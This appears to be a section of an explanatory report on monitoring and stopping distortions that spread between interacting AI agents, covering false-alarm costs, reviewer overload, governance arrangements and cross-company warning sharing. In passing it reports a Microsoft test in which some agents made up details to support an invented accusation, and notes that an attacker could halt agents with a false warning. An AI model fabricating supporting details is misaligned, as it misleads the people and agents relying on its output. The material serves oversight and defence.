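False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose it examines 10,000 runs a day, of which 20 contain a spreading distortion. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 118 alarms, of which only 18 are real. Checking them at 15 minutes each takes about 30 hours a day. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start to approve requests by reflex. They propose capping each reviewer's workload, pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds the cap,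 and planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm it could prevent and how much it would cost if the alarm were false. In this example, about 15% of alarms are real. If a quick response to a real distortion would prevent $10,000 of harm, the expected benefit is about $1,500 per alarm. If quarantining material costs $100 when the alarm is false, the expected cost across all alarms is $85 each, so quarantine is worthwhile. If halting the agents costs $5,000 when the alarm is false, the expected cost is $4,250, which is more than the benefit. An operator could therefore quarantine material automatically and halt the agents only after further evidence, if the loop is slow enough to wait for it. If the possible harm were $100,000, an immediate halt would be worthwhile too.

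### Who can see the spread, and who can stop it?

These responses assume that someone can observe the agents and has the authority to stop them. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| Arrangement | Who can see the spread | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, if it keeps complete logs | The same organisation |
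| Several organisations share rules | Each sees its own agents, and a shared platform may see the traffic between them | Each can stop its own agents, and the platform can block traffic if the rules allow it |
| No one governs the whole | Each operator sees its own agents and whatever is public | Each operator can stop only its own agents or reject what they receive |

A single organisation can use any of the four responses, but it may wrongly assume that it controls the whole system. Reid and colleagues give the example of a service built for human customers. If a customer sends an agent instead, the system then includes an agent the organisation can't inspect or shut down.

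When organisations share rules, their logs and monitoring tools aren't compatible by default. Their agreement can require joint tests, and the shared platform can restrict agents to monitored channels and tag data with its origin. These measures have to be in place before a distortion appears, because negotiating access to another company's logs could take weeks.

Agents A and B, which passed the wrong debt figure back and forth, had no shared governance. If A's operator discovered the error, it could correct A's summary but not B's article. It could ask B's operator for a correction only if it could identify that operator. Reid and colleagues expect governance in such open settings to depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Until those exist, they advise organisations to contain and verify every interaction.

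### Why firms may not share warnings

A distortion can be large overall but too small for any one organisation to notice. Suppose 80 agents at 40 companies repeat the same false claim, two at each company. If each company's monitor raises an alarm only after eight repetitions, no alarm will go off. A shared monitor could add up the reports from all the companies and easily detect the claim.

To detect and stop a spreading distortion in time, the companies would need a common way to recognise a claim even when agents reword it, and records that trace the different versions to their shared source. They would also have to agree on what the records mean. Reid and colleagues note that two organisations can use a field called "deadline" or "authorised" in the same message format and understand it differently. Somebody would have to receive the warnings and be able to act on them, at any hour if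 the feedback loop is fast. The companies would also need to agree in advance who pays when a false alarm stops everyone's agents.

Companies may be able to share warnings without sharing the underlying data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. In the trial, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Warnings about agent contamination may be harder to share this way, because the suspect claim itself could reveal what a company is researching or planning to buy.

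Even with such protection, a company might prefer to stay silent. A warning could reveal that its own agents failed, lead to legal claims or show competitors how its systems work. The company bears these risks, while much of the benefit goes to others. Reid and colleagues expect concerns about reputation to keep limiting public reports of agent failures. The best-known incident databases mostly record harms that are already public, so they leave out many subtle failures that companies discover internally.

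A shared warning system could also spread false claims. In Microsoft's test, some agents made up details to support an invented accusation. If agents could send warnings to every company, an attacker could halt them all with a false one. A warning should therefore link to the record that contradicts the suspect claim, so recipients can check it. If a feedback loop takes only seconds, they may have to quarantine the claim before checking the record.
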